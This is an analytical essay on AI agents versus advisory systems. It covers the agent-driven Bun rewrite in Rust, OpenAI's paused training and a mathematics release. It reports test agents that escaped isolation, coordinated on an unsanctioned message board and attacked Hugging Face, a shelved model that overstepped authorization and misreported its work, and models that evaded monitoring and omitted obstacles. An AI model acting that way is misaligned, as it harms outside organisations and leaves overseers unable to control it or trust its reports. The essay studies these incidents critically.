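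Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory manually. If they forget, the program slowly uses up memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it can crash. Rust prevents many of these mistakes. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to rewrite it in Rust, and says his team would never have done it by hand.

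He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He then tried the method on three files before running it on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults, and another made corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the new code, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. At the peak, about 64 agents ran at once and produced 1,300 lines a minute.

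The first full run went wrong within about two minutes because agents working on the same copy of the code interfered with each other's unsaved changes. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid the commands that caused this. He supervised the rest of the project in much the same way, reading the output and changing the process instead of repairing code himself.

Bun's existing automatic tests make nearly 1.4 million checks on one version of Linux. The new program passed all the tests on six platforms before Sumner merged it into the main version on 14 May. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One arose because a check contained a step that the program needed, and Rust, unlike Zig, removes checks of that kind from the version that users receive. By July, the new version had fixed 128 older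 bugs and ran 2% to 5% faster in Sumner's tests. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on it since June, and the programmer Willison (2026) found the names of Rust files in his installed copy.

An advisory system based on the same model could have written the same code, but someone would have had to save each file, run the tests and paste the errors back into the conversation. The agents saved their work 6,502 times. At five minutes per change, a person would have needed about 540 hours, or more than three months of full-time work, which is still much less than the three years of labour in Sumner's estimate. On these assumptions, most of the labour saved came from the model's skill at writing code, and its ability to act shortened the job from months to days. But that shorter time could have decided whether the project happened at all, since Sumner had planned only a week to test the idea.

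The task also suited agents unusually well. The old program showed exactly what the new one should do, tests could check the new program's behavior automatically, and no user depended on the new code while the agents were writing it. Sumner made the estimate of a year himself, and his employer sells the model, so the case is better evidence that agents can do such a job than of how much time they saved.

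### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI began testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the incident together with METR, the tests launched tens of thousands of agents. METR (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face.

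OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model about as large as its GPT-5.6 Sol. The models were running with reduced safeguards when they exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered other organisations' systems.

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face detected the attack, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models had carried it out. OpenAI has since reviewed its models' activity more widely and informed over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

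A system that could only return text might have described an attack, but it could not have connected to Hugging Face or posted on the message board. A person would have had to decide to carry out the attack. That restriction would have prevented the July intrusion, though it would not stop someone who wanted to attack Hugging Face and asked for advice. It would also have kept OpenAI from learning how its models behave as agents, and a company that sells agents has to let them act somewhere before it releases them.

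### Explanations of the agents' behaviour

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, written in September, Bengio attributes such behaviour to how developers train the models. A model first picks up traces of people's goals from the text it imitates, and reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. After training, the model keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming. Bengio uses words like "seek" and "try" as shorthand for this mechanism and does not claim that the models are conscious.

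According to Bengio, nobody has to give a system the goal of staying in operation or gaining control, because both help with almost any other goal. Cooperation can arise similarly when agents have overlapping goals, because each can do better by exchanging information with the others. This would explain a message board that nobody asked for. Bengio expects the behaviour to become more severe as models improve, because a more capable model is better at finding actions that lead to its goals. He thinks developers can prevent this by changing how they train the most advanced models.

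Bengio presents these ideas as hypotheses. They fit the incidents, but he already knew about the incidents when he wrote the post, and he founded LawZero to develop a different kind of system. A better test would be to train similar models with and without rewards for completing tasks and compare them in the same environment.

Other accounts focus more on the test itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Fortune (2026) said the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data, although METR later concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. In the view of Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and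 was fairly cautious as it mapped out what it could do.

Weak isolation can explain how the agents got out, but not why so many of them attacked another company to do better on a test. Training can help explain the attempts, though they would have failed without flaws in OpenAI's systems. In September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained it, so the company's monitoring may have improved, but models were still trying to get out.

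Bengio's explanation also applies to advisory systems. Developers reward models for answers that people approve of, and people often approve of hearing what they already believe. Taking tools away from a model trained this way stops it from breaking into a company, but it will still tend to flatter users, which can lead them to make harmful decisions.

### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI held back its most advanced models in several ways between August and November:

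| What OpenAI held back | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks, announced in August | Resumed with tighter security and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned training run | Still on hold in mid-August | Restarted on 28 August |
| Training, evaluation and inference with tool use for the most capable models | About 20 September to 1 October | Resumed without internet access |
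| GPT-6.1 Astra | Expected in October, shelved in September | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

OpenAI said in August that it was slowing down so that its safeguards could keep up with its models. Its September post *Path to Astra* gave the date on which the largest run restarted. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* gives the dates of the September pause and quotes the company as saying that work resumed 11 days after the pause began. The public learned this only on 23 October, three weeks after the pause ended.

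One of the August measures came close to turning agents into advisers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work in which they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. The measure did not cover work in which a model only answered questions. OpenAI later restored code execution in a more limited form and checked each kind of work before restarting it.

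OpenAI said its stricter standards had caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research, so a model that only answered questions evidently could not replace everything its agents had been doing. But the company gave no figure for the delay, and part of the cost came from rebuilding its research environments. In mid-August, many training and evaluation jobs for Astra, its most advanced line of models, were still waiting for more secure environments.

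OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert is serious, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is false. In that hour, agents working at the peak speed of the Bun project would write about 78,000 lines of code.

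Before restarting work on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired what they had found. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research also found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the flaws that affected its products' safeguards, but they had not verified this. These findings are evidence against relying on permissions alone.

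OpenAI's customers lost much less than its researchers did. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market when the September pause began. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, also reports that OpenAI launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in late September, apparently during the pause. Customers did not get GPT-6.1 Astra, which was supposed to be much better at working without human help.

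According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months later. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading checks on its written reasoning. OpenAI compared the new models with GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1 Astra, so the delay may still have produced a safer system than the one it shelved.

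Nobody has measured how much users lost because of these delays. One company chose them, and they lasted for days or weeks, so they are weak evidence of how much users would lose under the lasting restrictions that Aguirre and others have proposed. They do show that a leading company can briefly stop valuable work and remain competitive.

### Mathematics from a single agent

On 6 October, five days after the September pause ended, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an internal model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* counts 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Citing *Scientific American*, the newspaper reports that nearly all the results came from one agent responding to one prompt. OpenAI had used a large swarm of agents for an earlier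 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

The word "agent" leaves open whether the model worked out the proofs entirely in text or also ran calculations and checked its steps with other software. If it worked only in text, the manuscripts are a striking example of what a system can do by answering alone. If it used tools, the manuscripts support Branwen's view that a system answers better when it can act, though its actions need not have affected anything outside the computer it ran on.

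In both cases, people received a manuscript and could decide whether to believe, publish or ignore it. The model therefore served as an adviser, even if it worked as an agent while producing the manuscript. That does not make it a Scientist AI, since a model can produce a proof without being trained only to give honest probabilities.

Mathematics is well suited to AI advice because a computer can sometimes check an answer that people find hard to follow. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. That leaves more than 200 results for people to check. Even with a Lean proof, somebody has to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem. If the translation leaves out a difficult condition, the computer may verify the answer to an easier question.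 Nobody had confirmed these translations by 10 October. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

The model's success rate depends on what counts as a success:

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9% |
| A claimed full solution | About 234 | 6% |
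| A complete Lean proof | About 156 | 4% |

All three shares are far below the 45% that Leech and colleagues cite from an earlier OpenAI announcement. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so others cannot easily judge how much help the model received with the rest.

### Why cases do not give a rate

The Bun project shows that agents can rewrite a large program, and the intrusion shows that they can attack an outside company without anyone telling them to. One case is enough to establish each of these facts, but to learn how often agents do either, researchers also need to know how many times agents had the opportunity.

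In the July tests, if "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were at most about 3.5% of the total. But the agents shared information and copied each other's discoveries, so they did not make 700 independent decisions. Their attacks may amount to one incident in one badly isolated test, and nobody has published how many similar tests passed without trouble. The models also had fewer safeguards than those sold to the public, so the figure is weak evidence of how ordinary customers' agents behave.

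Larger collections of incidents also don't show how often agents misbehave. METR's Frontier Risk Report from May, which drew partly on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. That would be about one incident in 230 runs if there were 10,000 runs in total, but about one in 23,000 if there were a million.

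Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Common Dreams describes a study by the Center for Long-Term Resilience that collected thousands of cases from users of the social network X. It found nearly five times as many reports of AI systems lying or disobeying as in the previous October. But if people had used agents two and a half times as much and been twice as likely to post about bad behaviour, reports would have risen fivefold even if the agents behaved as before. Agents may well have become worse, but counting posts cannot establish by how much.

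The public record also depends on which incidents companies notice and choose to disclose. Hugging Face noticed the July attack and disclosed it, but another company might have missed it or kept quiet to protect its reputation. After OpenAI began looking for other incidents, it had to inform more than 100 organisations. Outside investigators also depend on developers' cooperation. Redwood Research praised OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which another company could have refused to share.

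The public sees a similarly selective sample of successes. Sumner did not expect the rewrite to work when he began his week of testing. If it had failed, he could have deleted the code and gone back to fixing bugs in the old version, and few people would have heard about it. Other teams may have tried similar projects and quietly given up. OpenAI's mathematics release is more informative because the company said how many problems it had tried. Software companies could similarly announce large agent projects before starting them, and developers could publish the number of test runs along with the number of escapes.
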